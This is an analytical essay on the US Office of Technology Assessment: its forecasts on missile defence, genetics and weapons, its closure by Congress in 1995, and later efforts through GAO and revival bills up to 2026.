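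But Congress had been making such cuts since before the software study existed. Scribner, in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, reports that it reduced the request for fiscal 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. Scribner also mentions other sobering studies by scientists, and anger in Congress at the administration's new reading of the treaty that limited missile defences. The programme also continued. Cooper (1992), in *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget*, shows its director still arguing with Congress over money four years later, and blaming a Congressional Budget Office analysis for much of the misunderstanding. The Office of Technology Assessment probably strengthened the sceptics' case, but no single decision can be traced to it.

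### Genetic engineering

In the mid-1970s, biologists worried that recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different sources, might turn a harmless laboratory bacterium into a dangerous one. In 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. Thirty members of the House asked the Office of Technology Assessment for a study in 1976, when an assessment could still have informed the first rules. The Office's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) appeared five years later.

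By then the subject had grown to cover drugs, chemicals, food, crops, farm animals and patents. The panel included academic geneticists, people from two companies in the field, and a health and safety official from a chemical workers' union. The Office held a workshop on public perceptions of genetics and sent drafts to sixty reviewers. One appendix gives a timetable for the commercial production of compounds by engineered microbes, so the staff were willing to predict when benefits would arrive.

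The Office found that early fears of creating and accidentally releasing a dangerous microbe were largely unfounded, and that genetic engineering had so far caused no demonstrable harm. It did not call the techniques free of risk, however, and it wanted strict controls to remain on work with disease-causing organisms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* points out that most biologists in the field had reached the same view over the previous few years, and that the National Institutes of Health had already relaxed its guidelines. The Office's report therefore confirmed a change of opinion that had mostly taken place, and it came too late to affect the decision that the thirty members probably had in mind.

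The record since then fits the Office's ranking. Laboratories worldwide now use these techniques routinely, and nobody has traced an epidemic to the ordinary gene-cloning experiments that caused the first alarm. The serious disputes have concerned work on pathogens. In 2011 two research groups reported making a bird flu virus able to spread between ferrets, and in 2014 the US government paused funding for some research of this type.

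Years without a disaster are much stronger evidence against a large risk than against a small one. Suppose that gene cloning had carried a one-in-ten chance of a disaster each year. The chance of getting through the 45 years from 1981 to 2026 without one would be 0.9⁴⁵, or less than 1%. If the yearly risk had been one in a thousand, the chance would be about 96%. The absence of disasters is therefore good evidence against the worst fears of the 1970s, but it hardly helps distinguish a yearly risk of one in a thousand from a risk of zero. A hazard that could kill millions might be unacceptable even at one in a thousand.

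In the 1980s the argument moved from laboratory accidents to deliberate outdoor releases of engineered organisms. The Office of Technology Assessment and the National Science Foundation held a workshop on the genetic questions in November 1985. The Office's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988) covered both the genetic and the ecological issues that field tests raised. A National Academy of Sciences committee (1989) considered such releases and found no evidence that recombinant techniques, or gene transfer between unrelated species, created unique hazards. It concluded that scientists knew enough to guide the safe use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory.

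Farmers in several countries have since grown engineered crops over very large areas without an ecological catastrophe. The best-documented environmental problem is the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds, which arose mainly because farmers sprayed the same chemicals year after year on crops engineered to tolerate them, not because a dangerous organism escaped from a test plot. A small field test would probably not have revealed this problem. An assessor who approves an experiment based on its immediate effects may still know little about what will happen when millions of people use the result.

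### The 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction

In 1993 the Office published two reports on weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons), one on their proliferation and the other on the technologies behind them. Reading about the three classes together lets legislators judge where controls and intelligence matter most. According to The New Atlantis, college courses later used both reports as primers.

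The best-known use in Congress of the Office's reports on weapons of mass destruction came after somebody posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001. Henry Kelly, a former employee of the Office, recalled that members "scrounged up" the old reports to look for guidance. The Office had closed six years before, so nobody was left to update the analysis or answer questions about it. The episode shows that a good reference work can remain valuable long after its funding ends, but not that the Office had foreseen the attack. The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory. A study of proliferation, which usually means the spread of weapons to more countries, can easily miss that kind of research hazard.

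These reports also carried a risk that most of the Office's work did not, because a clear comparison of weapons that helps legislators rank threats may also help an attacker choose a weapon. The Pentagon insisted on secrecy about missile defence, while the Office pressed for openness. The case for withholding some detail is stronger for biological weapons, because an attacker needs far fewer resources to use them than a country needs to defeat a missile shield.

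### Missing probabilities and missing checks

In these reports the Office usually expressed uncertainty in words. It called the prospect of a perfect defence remote and the chance of a software failure significant, and it said that genetic techniques were not totally without risk. The staff defined a catastrophic failure as a 90% loss of performance but gave no figure for its probability, which a calculation of expected harm would also require.

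Carter gave a reasonable argument for this caution, warning that even if analysts could quantify every technical uncertainty, some doubt would remain about a system that nobody had tried in war. But the Office could have expressed that doubt by giving a wide range, rather than a single precise figure that would have hidden it. Others could then have checked later whether the Office's ranges were about right.

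The Office also said little about whether scientists should do the research at all. In 1988 it reported broad agreement that significant parts of SDI research served the national interest, but disagreement over whether they belonged in a programme aimed at early deployment. It declined to discuss that question because it was outside the Office's mandate. By the time the 1981 report offered Congress options on research funding, regulation, patents and public involvement, the research had been under way for years. The Office answered the questions members of Congress had asked, which were about feasibility and regulation. An assessor of research hazards would need a mandate that explicitly includes the option of not doing the research.

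No published study appears to compare the Office's predictions systematically with later events. The Office's own review in 1993 examined the quality of 18 reports but did not test whether their forecasts had come true. The Congressional Research Service's long survey of complaints about the Office covers duplication, lateness, usefulness, bias, cost and public participation, but has no separate heading for accuracy. The closest criticism in the survey, taken from Sclove, is that the Office failed to identify social effects that might arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact. Holt said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful, and The New Atlantis praises the prescience of some of them, but neither counted the forecasts that proved wrong.

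Arguments about the Office's bias were harder to settle because its forecasts had not been scored. If the Office had kept a list of dated predictions across all its subjects, critics could have checked whether it was consistently too pessimistic about weapons or about conservative policies. Someone could still try this, because the reports are public and AI systems could extract the forecasts quickly. They would first have to decide what "remote" and "significant" meant, which even careful readers could not agree on in 1988.

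## Why Congress closed the Office in 1995

Congress stopped funding the Office during a drive to cut its own spending. The accuracy of the Office's forecasts had almost nothing to do with the decision, and several members who wanted the Office closed praised its work.

### From the election to the final law

In November 1994 the Republicans won the Senate and, for the first time in 40 years, the House. They had promised smaller government and wanted to start with Congress itself. In December, Republican senators agreed on changes to the legislative branch's budget aimed at saving $200 million, and their conference endorsed closing the Office. Kunkle quotes a Senate Republican committee's view that the Congressional Research Service, a branch of the Library of Congress that answers members' questions, could probably take over many of the Office's duties.

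According to the Congressional Research Service, the House never formally appointed members to the Office's board in the new Congress, leaving only the senators. This looks like an early sign that House leaders had given up on the Office, but its practical effect is unclear, because in a June debate in the Congressional Record (1995) one representative praised Amo Houghton as the board's finest chairman and another spoke as a member of the board.

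Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee on the legislative budget, held a hearing on the Office on 26 May. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) reported little sign that he had changed his mind about closing it. On 15 June the House Appropriations Committee sent the full House a bill with no money for the Office. Because the Office depended on a yearly appropriation, leaving it out of the bill was enough to close it unless its supporters won a vote to restore the money.

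Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, proposed restoring $18.6 million. Houghton, a New York Republican who had run the glassmaker Corning, offered a substitute that would have moved the Office into the Congressional Research Service with $15 million instead of about $22 million, and cut 50 of its 190 jobs. To pay for this, it would have taken $16.6 million from the rest of the Library of Congress.

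| Date in 1995 | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | House replaces Fazio's amendment with Houghton's | 228–201 in favour |
| 21 June | House votes on adding the amended text to the bill | 213–214, lost |
| 22 June | House votes on the same text again | 220–204 in favour |
| 20 July | Senate votes to set aside a similar $15 million amendment | 54–45 in favour |
| 27 July | Negotiators from both chambers settle the bill | Office closes |

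The one-vote defeat on 21 June caused an uproar. Democrats complained that the chair had closed the vote while two of their members stood at the front of the chamber with their voting cards out. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, defended the procedure the next day but acknowledged that Republican supporters of Houghton's plan felt robbed of a victory. House leaders agreed to vote again. The Congressional Record for 22 June shows that the House then reversed the defeat and adopted the transfer, even though Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill, told members that the Speaker strongly opposed it.

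In the Senate, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, tried to restore the money in committee and lost. He tried again on the floor, this time without taking money from the Library. His amendment would have taken about 1% from several accounts, mostly for buildings and grounds, and nearly 2% from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Mack moved to table the amendment, which would kill it without a direct vote. According to the Congressional Record, Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat who had chaired the same subcommittee for six years, joined him. The motion passed, but if five senators had switched sides, both chambers would have voted to keep a smaller Office.

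Negotiators usually compromise between the two chambers' bills, but Packard had promised to fight for closure in the negotiations, and Mack agreed with him. Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* reports that the negotiators decided on 27 July to close the Office. *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from COSSA, an association of social scientists, says that they accepted Reid's description of the Office as "a luxury".

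Houghton (1995) used *In Memoriam* to thank the Office's staff of more than 200 and to give 29 September as its closing date. A few days after that date, President Clinton vetoed the bill that ended the Office's funding, but for a reason unrelated to the Office. He objected to Congress funding itself before it had funded the rest of the government. He signed a second version in November. Congress provided $3.6 million to close down the Office.

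### Duplication and bias

Packard mainly argued to the House that the Office duplicated other agencies' work. He said the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office both had people who worked on science, and Congress could turn to the National Academy of Sciences or hire contractors for anything else. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on the Office's board, replied in a Senate statement printed in the Congressional Record. He said that only 4% of the General Accounting Office's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, compared with 58% of the Office's staff, and that the agency's auditors had relied on the Office for the technical parts of some studies. He added that the board screened proposals to prevent duplicate work.

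Reid compared the Office's 50 major reports in the previous year with the Congressional Research Service's 11,000. On those figures, each of the Office's reports cost about $440,000. The Research Service had a budget of about $60 million, so its reports cost at most about $5,500 each. This gap suggests that the two agencies did different kinds of work. Neither Packard nor Reid named a study by the Office that another agency had already done.

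The agencies that were supposed to take over the Office's work were also losing capacity. The House bill froze the Research Service's budget and cut the General Accounting Office's by 15%, as part of a planned 25% cut over two years. David Skaggs, a Colorado Democrat, told the House that there was nowhere else to put the Office's functions.

The duplication argument cannot explain why the Office closed in 1995 and not earlier. Kunkle found the same concern in the debates before the 1972 Act. The Congressional Research Service's history quotes Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat, raising it in 1979, when Democrats controlled both chambers and kept the Office open.

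Packard, Reid and Mack also asked why the Office had never studied the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993 after the government had spent about $2 billion. Packard said that the Office had refused to study it. Hollings replied, in the Congressional Record, that a committee had to ask, and that the chairmen already favoured the project and "did not want that study". This defence was incomplete, since the board and the director could also start an assessment. But if Hollings was right about the chairmen, the request rule had let the project's supporters avoid an independent study. An assessor of research hazards would have the same problem if it could act only when the people promoting a line of research asked it to.

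The floor debates give little support to the second common explanation, that Republicans thought the Office was biased, especially after the dispute over missile defence. Packard said that the Office had "good, solid professionals", and Reid and Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican who also favoured closure, praised its work. Some of the Office's defenders are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican who supported missile defence, said that the Office's reports had helped to justify an extra $800 million for it. Orrin Hatch, who had been furious about the Office's plans in the late 1970s, co-sponsored Hollings's amendment.

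Bias could still have played a part despite the lack of public complaints. An opponent who distrusted the Office could win more votes by talking about thrift, and resentment from the 1980s may have made some Republicans less willing to rescue it. But the quarrel over missile defence was several years old by 1995, so it explains the timing of the closure no better than duplication does.

### A symbolic saving

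Packard described the bill as important "in a symbolic sense". The legislative branch took 0.12% of the federal budget, by his figures, and the Office accounted for less than 1% of that, or about 11 cents of every $10,000 the government spent. Coates reports in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* that Republican leaders said they wanted to show their commitment to smaller government by starting with Congress itself, but adds that other factors were clearly involved. Hollings accused his colleagues of wanting a "Brownie point" for their next campaign.

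The best evidence for this explanation is that the House did not need the money to stay within its budget limit. Its bill was already about $26 million under the limit, more than the Office's entire budget. Fazio suggested that moving the Office from rented space into a federal building would save another $2 million a year. A party that wanted only to save money could have kept a cheaper Office, as Houghton proposed.

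But the Office's budget was about a tenth of what Republicans wanted to cut. Their target was $200 million, and the final bill cut $205.7 million and 2,614 jobs, according to another entry in the Congressional Record. Closing the Office also let them show that they had eliminated an entire agency, which a series of small cuts would not have done. Reid argued that if Congress could not cut the Office, it could not cut anything.

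Congress's wish to set an example by cutting its own budget fits the timing of the closure better than the other explanations. Critics had complained for years that the Office was slow, biased or redundant, but Congress had kept it open. In 1995, Congress had a new majority that had promised to shrink the institution and had a savings target to meet.

The Office's supporters answered that it saved far more than it cost. Several members of Congress credited it with helping to save $368 million, about 17 times its annual budget, on a computer purchase by the Social Security Administration. Grassley claimed a further $60 billion in savings, because Congress had given a synthetic fuels programme $20 billion instead of the proposed $80 billion after the Office testified that the larger sum was too much. Crediting the Office's testimony with the whole difference is generous, since many other things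 affect a decision of that size.

Even the more believable savings did little to help the Office, because they appeared in other agencies' budgets. Reid complained that his subcommittee could not touch spending on aircraft or space stations and could deal only with the small bill in front of it. The subcommittee therefore had to count the Office's full cost, but could not count savings elsewhere towards its target. An assessor that prevents a research accident would have a harder case to make, because an accident that never happens does not appear as a saving in any budget.

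### Who would miss the Office

The Federation of American Scientists' explanation, that too few members relied on the Office, addresses why it had few defenders but not why it closed in 1995. Reid told the Senate that members' staffs depended on the Congressional Research Service rather than the Office to answer constituents. Houghton, who was trying to save the Office, admitted that the issue did not affect many members back in their districts. Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat who voted for the transfer, listed the Office's downsizing among the bill's "worthwhile reforms" in a constituent newsletter that he put on the record as *Congressional Reform* (1995).

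Houghton's amendment also lost support because it took the $15 million from the Library of Congress, which was much more popular than the Office. James Billington, the Librarian of Congress, telephoned Packard twice in 24 hours to oppose it. Packard told the House that the Library would lose 306 jobs and do a quarter less cataloguing. Fazio insisted that negotiators could make up the Library's loss later, but the amendment before the House still included the cut.

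Few members had a personal reason to care about the Office, partly because the request rule made the minority go through a committee's chair. House Republicans had been in the minority for four decades, and those who entered in 1995 had never had a chance to use the Office. Several of the Republicans who defended it now led committees or subcommittees, and some described what it had done for them. Michael Oxley of Ohio had asked it to estimate what new wiretapping requirements would cost telephone companies, because the industry and the FBI disagreed widely. He was expecting the final report the next month.

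The recorded votes of 22 June allow a rough test of this explanation. Thirty-one Republicans voted for the transfer. Only three of them, Jim Bunn, Fred Heineman and William Martini, were among the more than 70 who had entered the House after the 1994 election. That is about 4% of the newcomers, compared with about 18% of longer-serving Republicans. This gap is what we would expect if members learned to value the Office by using it. But the newcomers were also, as a group, more committed to cutting government, and we cannot separate the two causes using the vote alone. Most longer-serving Republicans also voted against the Office, so familiarity was far from enough to win their support.

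The Office had defenders, and a majority of the House voted for a smaller version of it against the Speaker's wishes. But it lacked support among the few people who controlled the bill at the end, and no members would have made its survival a condition of their vote. AIP had warned in June that Congress very rarely rejects the final version of a spending bill. Once the negotiators left the Office out, its supporters would have had to defeat Congress's entire budget to save it.

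### What the closure left behind

Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act, so the Office's powers, board and request rule are still in federal law. To reopen the Office, Congress would need to appropriate funds and fill the seats on the board and the advisory council, which is why later attempts to revive it have concentrated on spending bills. The closure also shows how little protection a statute gives an assessment office. In 1995, Congress could close the Office by deciding not to fund it that year, without voting on whether it still needed early warning of technology's effects.

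The closure interrupted work in progress. Constance Morella, a Maryland Republican, listed unfinished studies of weapons proliferation, the human genome project, air traffic control, nuclear waste and telecommunications networks. Senator John Glenn mentioned one on how the United States should respond after a country acquired weapons of mass destruction. Fazio complained that the House committee's bill provided no money even to finish such studies.

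Packard had promised that other agencies would take over the Office's essential functions. Vote Smart's bill summary, *Appropriations Bill FY96, Legislative Branch*, says that the bill assigned the plan for transferring them to the Architect of the Capitol, the official who looks after Congress's buildings. No agency took over the Office's staff and programme as a unit. Members still had the National Academies, the Congressional Research Service and a shrinking General Accounting Office. Congress did not begin to build up technology assessment at the General Accounting Office until fiscal 2002.

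Scientific bodies had predicted that closing the Office would do serious harm. The American Association for the Advancement of Science called it a "strategic error", and the presidents of the national academies warned that the quality of advice to Congress would fall. These were informed opinions, but they came from organisations whose members had worked with the Office. No published study appears to have measured the harm.

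Such a study would be difficult because the House cut its committee staff by a third in the same year and Congress sharply reduced the General Accounting Office, so a later decline in technical understanding could have had several causes. A researcher could compare how well committees that had often used the Office and committees that had not handled technical bills before and after 1995. The comparison would still leave out the early warnings the Office might have written had it stayed open, which is the loss Daddario would have cared about most.

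## The assessment unit at the Government Accountability Office and the attempts to revive the Office, 2002–2026

### From a pilot study to a permanent team

In fiscal 2002 Congress told its auditor, the General Accounting Office, to try a technology assessment as a pilot. The office assessed the use of biometrics, the recognition of people by their fingerprints, faces or eyes, to control the country's borders. The subject suited an auditor because the technology was already on sale and much of the question was its cost. The staff judged several kinds of biometrics ready for use at borders and estimated that introducing them would cost billions of dollars.

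The auditor, renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about one a year, whereas Senator Reid had counted 50 major reports from the old Office in a single year.

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of whether it needed a separate body to advise it on science. The National Academy of Public Administration did the study and recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office for a congressional science adviser. It did not evaluate reopening the old Office, reasoning that Congress had been building up GAO since 2002. Its advice is therefore weak evidence that GAO was a better place for the work than a revived Office.

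Meanwhile, in 2019, GAO created a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics at Congress's direction, and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Gene Dodaro, then comptroller general (the head of GAO), wrote to House appropriators in June 2025 that the agency had tripled its science and technology capacity since 2019. If Dodaro was counting from the original 49 analysts, the team had reached its target.

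### How the team's work differs from the old Office's

In that letter, Dodaro counted 32 technology assessments on subjects including generative AI, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine. That is roughly five a year, many more than in the early years but still far below the old Office's output.

The team also publishes much shorter work, including quick explainers called "Spotlights". The one on AI agents, published in September 2025, was two pages long. The old Office's products typically ran to between 100 and 300 pages, according to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025). Analysts also advise members of Congress and their staff informally. In November 2024, GAO published the first of a planned yearly series of horizon-scanning reports, which look for technologies that could affect Americans' lives within ten years.

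GAO's rule on who can request work is looser than the old Office's. Dodaro told appropriators that 95% of the agency's work came from legal mandates or from requests by Congress and individual legislators. He had started the rest on his own authority, mostly in high-risk areas. A member of Congress worried about a line of research can therefore ask GAO directly, without first persuading a committee chair, although GAO may put other requests first.

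Unlike the old Office, the team has no board of legislators over it. GAO has a single head, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for a 15-year term. In 1995 Senator Grassley thought this a serious weakness, along with GAO's staff and traditions, which he called "primarily those of an audit and program evaluation unit". GAO has hired many scientists since then, so his point about the staff is out of date. His point about the traditions is harder to dismiss, because auditors usually compare what an agency did with what a law or standard required, and a new line of research may have no such standard.

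### A review of research on dangerous pathogens

GAO's work on enhanced pathogens shows both the uses and the limits of an auditor's approach. In January 2023 it published a review of how the Department of Health and Human Services screened experiments that might make a dangerous virus or bacterium spread more easily or cause worse disease. The review was an audit of the department's oversight rather than a technology assessment, but it dealt with a research hazard more directly than an assessment of generative AI, a technology companies were already selling.

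Under the department's rules, a funding agency had to refer a proposal for special review if it "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use such an enhanced pathogen. GAO found that the department had not set a standard for interpreting the phrase. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether the same proposal had to be referred. GAO recommended that the department write a standard.

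In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that defined an outcome as reasonably anticipated if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy cannot be credited to GAO alone, because a federal advisory board on biosecurity had also called for changes in early 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

The review still concerned a decision in which a forecast determines whether research goes ahead. But "non-trivial" in the new definition is as vague as the old Office's "significant". GAO examined the procedure and left the department to judge how dangerous any particular experiment was.

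### The budget fights of 2025 and 2026

GAO's budget rose from $590 million in fiscal 2019 to $812 million in fiscal 2024, according to a table in the National Taxpayers Union's *Cutting Congress's Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake*. The science team therefore grew while the agency's overall budget was growing. Congress then held the budget flat in fiscal 2025.

On 23 June 2025 a subcommittee of the House Appropriations Committee voted to cut GAO's budget to $415.4 million. The vote was 6–4 on party lines, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill*. David Valadao, the California Republican who chaired the subcommittee, said that Congress had a responsibility "to lead by example" in reducing spending. Republicans had made a similar argument when they closed the Office in 1995. Republican appropriators also said they wanted to curtail GAO's "self-directed,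 liberal initiatives".

Democrats instead called the cut retribution for GAO's investigations of the Trump administration. A 1974 law restricts the president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated, and GAO reports violations to Congress. By mid-2025 the agency had found that the administration had unlawfully withheld funds, and according to Adriano Espaillat, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, it had nearly 40 more investigations open.

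The Democrats' explanation fits the figures better. Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025) reports the Republicans' estimate that the whole bill would spend about $51 million less than the year before. GAO alone would lose $396.5 million, nearly eight times as much, while the Capitol Police would get an increase of more than 10%. The complaint about self-directed work does not explain the size of the cut either, if Dodaro was right that such work made up only 5% of the total. No Republican quoted in these accounts admitted to retribution, but a year later the House bill also included a clause to stop GAO from suing over withheld funds without Congress's specific authorisation. That clause is hard to explain if appropriators only wanted to save money.

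Dodaro warned that the cut would force GAO to shed at least 2,200 people, or 63% of its staff, at once. The agency would stop work that committees had requested and move the remaining staff to work that the law required. It would also end technical assistance to Congress, which it had provided more than 1,100 times in 2024, according to Duffany (2025), in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. Investment in science and technology would shrink, and Dodaro expected to lose highly specialised people. A technology assessment that a committee had requested would therefore have had little protection unless a law also required it.

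The Senate did not agree. Its Appropriations Committee approved $812 million on 10 July by 26 to 1, as MeriTalk reported, and GAO received about that amount for fiscal 2026. The House tried again the next spring. On 30 April 2026 the subcommittee approved a bill for fiscal 2027 that would cut GAO's funding by $200 million and eliminate about 1,000 jobs, according to a letter to appropriators from the Project On Government Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against waste and abuse of power. The full committee advanced the bill in May.

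| Date | Decision | Budget for GAO |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | House subcommittee approves a bill for fiscal 2026 | $415.4 million |
| July 2025 | Senate committee approves its version | $812 million |
| Fiscal 2026 | Congress settles the budget | about $812 million |
| April–May 2026 | House subcommittee, then full committee, approve a bill for fiscal 2027 | about $612 million |
| November 2026 | Senate Republicans publish a draft for fiscal 2027 | $860 million |

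Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, describes the Senate draft as an attempt to avoid contentious changes. The draft leaves out the clause on lawsuits and would give GAO nearly 6% more than in fiscal 2026. The Project On Government Oversight's figures imply that GAO had asked for almost exactly this amount.

Neither bill had become law by 8 December 2026, three days before the government's temporary funding was due to expire. House leaders had proposed a simple extension to 19 March, while Senate leaders wanted to attach defence, farming and other measures to theirs (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). Temporary extensions usually hold agencies at existing funding levels (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Unless Congress made an exception for GAO, either plan would keep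 its budget near $812 million and leave any decision to change it to the Congress that meets in January.

A flat budget is a cut after inflation, and Daniel Schuman, who heads the American Governance Institute, predicted in 2025 that GAO would have to reduce its staff even if its budget stayed the same. Dodaro's percentages imply a workforce of about 3,500 in June 2025, and press reports put it at about 3,000 in November 2026. The second figure is rounded, so the true fall may be smaller.

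### At risk because of other people's work

In both years the dispute was over withheld money and GAO's alleged political bias, and none of the complaints described here was about a technology assessment. If the science team had about 140 analysts, it made up around 4% of GAO's workforce. Its analysts risked losing their jobs over legal findings that others in the agency had made, and being more accurate or neutral themselves would not have helped them.

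The old Office had its own item in the spending bill, which made it easier for legislators to single out. GAO's science team has no item of its own, but it shares in any punishment that legislators aim at GAO as a whole.

The assessment unit also benefits from GAO's political support. More than 100 House Democrats wrote to oppose the 2025 cut, and a coalition of centre-right groups led by the R Street Institute, a think tank, urged senators to reconsider it. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, credited GAO with identifying $67.5 billion in savings and more efficient practices in 2024. The old Office had also claimed large savings, but from a few studies, while GAO can list new savings every year. Few of these allies were defending technology assessment in particular, but their support for GAO in effect defended it too.

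### The vacancy at the head of GAO

GAO has also had no permanent head since the end of 2025, when Dodaro finished his 15-year term. Orice Williams Brown has served as acting comptroller general since then. Under a 1980 law, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates to the president. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that Republicans skipped this step in November 2026. Staff of the responsible Senate committee asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon and gave them until 8 a.m. the next day. When Democrats protested, Rand Paul, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that they had known about the vacancy for months.

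In the late 1990s, and again in 2010, the commission's members could not agree, and each party sent the president its own list of candidates. But the commission did meet and interview candidates, and in the 1990s President Clinton chose David Walker, whose name was on both parties' lists and on Clinton's own.

On 16 November President Trump nominated Eric Ueland to head GAO. Ueland is a senior official in the White House budget office, which is responsible for much of the withholding of funds that GAO has called illegal. In September GAO found that the administration broke the law by cancelling $810 million in spending without Congress's approval, and the budget director, Russ Vought, responded that the agency had become "hyper partisan". Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, calls the choice of a top official from the budget office unprecedented.

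A Senate committee approved Eric Ueland's nomination to lead the GAO on 1 December in a party-line vote (Bracken, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, 2026). Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, insisted that the Senate vote on Ueland separately rather than in a batch with other nominees (Heckman, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026). John Curtis of Utah, another Republican who had found the nomination too partisan, later said that Ueland had persuaded him (Talking Points Memo, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'*, 2026). The timing matters because Democrats expect to control the Senate from January, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised a bipartisan selection (Heckman, *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*, 2026).

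A 15-year term is meant to free the comptroller general from political pressure, but it also makes each appointment more valuable to whoever controls it. Someone confirmed in December 2026 could stay until 2041. The comptroller general decides how much of GAO's budget and staff goes to the science team, and could therefore let the team shrink without any vote in Congress or protect it through several years of tight budgets.

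### Attempts to bring back the Office

Some members of Congress never accepted GAO as a replacement. Rush Holt, the physicist who defended the Office's work on missile defence, repeatedly proposed amendments to restore its funding. The closest attempt came in 2019, when Democrats controlled the House and put $6 million for the Office into the spending bill for fiscal 2020, less than a fifth of its last annual budget after adjusting for inflation. The House passed the bill, but the final law contained no money for the Office.

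Cahlink (2019), in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, found Republican appropriators cautious rather than hostile. Jaime Herrera Beutler, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, wanted to wait for the National Academy of Public Administration's study and complained that "we keep adding, adding, adding" to government. Newt Gingrich, who had presided over the closure as Speaker, was much harsher, describing the Office's staff as largely liberal Democrats who had given Congress "inadequate and often bad advice". His comments make perceived liberal bias a more plausible motive for the closure than the polite floor speeches of 1995 suggested, although he was writing 24 years later.

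That same year Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and Tillis introduced matching bills to reopen the Office as the Congressional Office of Technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill's Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group*. Takano and his allies have pursued the idea in every Congress since.

| Year | Attempt | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6 million in the House spending bill | Passed the House, absent from the final law |
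| 2019–2020 | Bill to reopen and rename the Office | 51 House cosponsors, one of them Republican |
| 2021–2022 | Reintroduced bill | 31 House cosponsors |
| 2023–2024 | Reintroduced bill | 11 House cosponsors |
| May 2025 | Letter asking for $6 million | 34 House Democrats |
| October 2026 | H.R. 10946, a new version of the bill | One Republican and three Democratic cosponsors at its launch |

The number of cosponsors fell as GAO's team grew. Members may have decided that GAO was meeting the need, or they may have seen little point in signing a bill that kept failing. Tillis, who had backed the Senate version twice, did not plan to sponsor it again before he retired.

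Takano introduced H.R. 10946 in the last week of October 2026, about two months before the end of the Congress. It has one Republican cosponsor, Jay Obernolte of California. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. It would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. The bill does not specify how much funding the office would get.

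The deadline addresses the most common complaint about the old Office, that its reports came too late. Robert Walker, the former science committee chairman, told Cahlink about an energy report that arrived some six months after Congress had passed a major energy bill, although he thought some of the report's options were better than those in the law. Two weeks would also suit a funder who must decide within a month whether to fund a risky experiment.

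But nobody can do a full assessment with panels and outside reviewers in two weeks. If quick questions always came first, the new office would struggle to study anything nobody had asked about. It might come to resemble the Congressional Research Service and so revive the charge of duplication.

The limit on leave has a similar drawback. People who have just come from a laboratory know what their field is about to attempt, which helps them spot research hazards. But someone who stays for only a year could not finish a two-year study, and might hesitate to criticise colleagues or an employer they would soon rejoin. The office would need permanent staff for long studies and clear rules on conflicts of interest.

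### A separate office or a larger team

Supporters of a separate office argue that assessment needs people whose main job is to look ahead. The 34 representatives who signed the 2025 letter stressed the old Office's depth and its extensive use of outside experts. Schuman wants an independent body with its own budget line and close ties to members, which would keep it out of disputes over GAO's legal findings. In a 2020 paper, Schuman and Zach Graves also proposed changing the old model to provide faster reports, more help for ordinary members, attention to ethics, some of the citizen participation used abroad, and a director with more freedom from the board. They had welcomed the 2019 bills as a first step.

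The main argument for GAO's team is that it already has analysts, a budget and years of published work, while a new office would have to recruit staff and earn the trust of both parties. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, said in 2025 that the agency could meet "almost any congressional S&T need". He had an obvious interest in the claim, and the number of reports GAO has published does not show whether they were accurate or whether anyone acted on them.

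In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, published a draft bill to make the team a permanent part of GAO by law. Under the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), the comptroller general would appoint the team's director after consulting the relevant committees. The commission also wants Congress to pay for more horizon scanning. When it published the draft, the commission was still inviting members to sponsor the bill.

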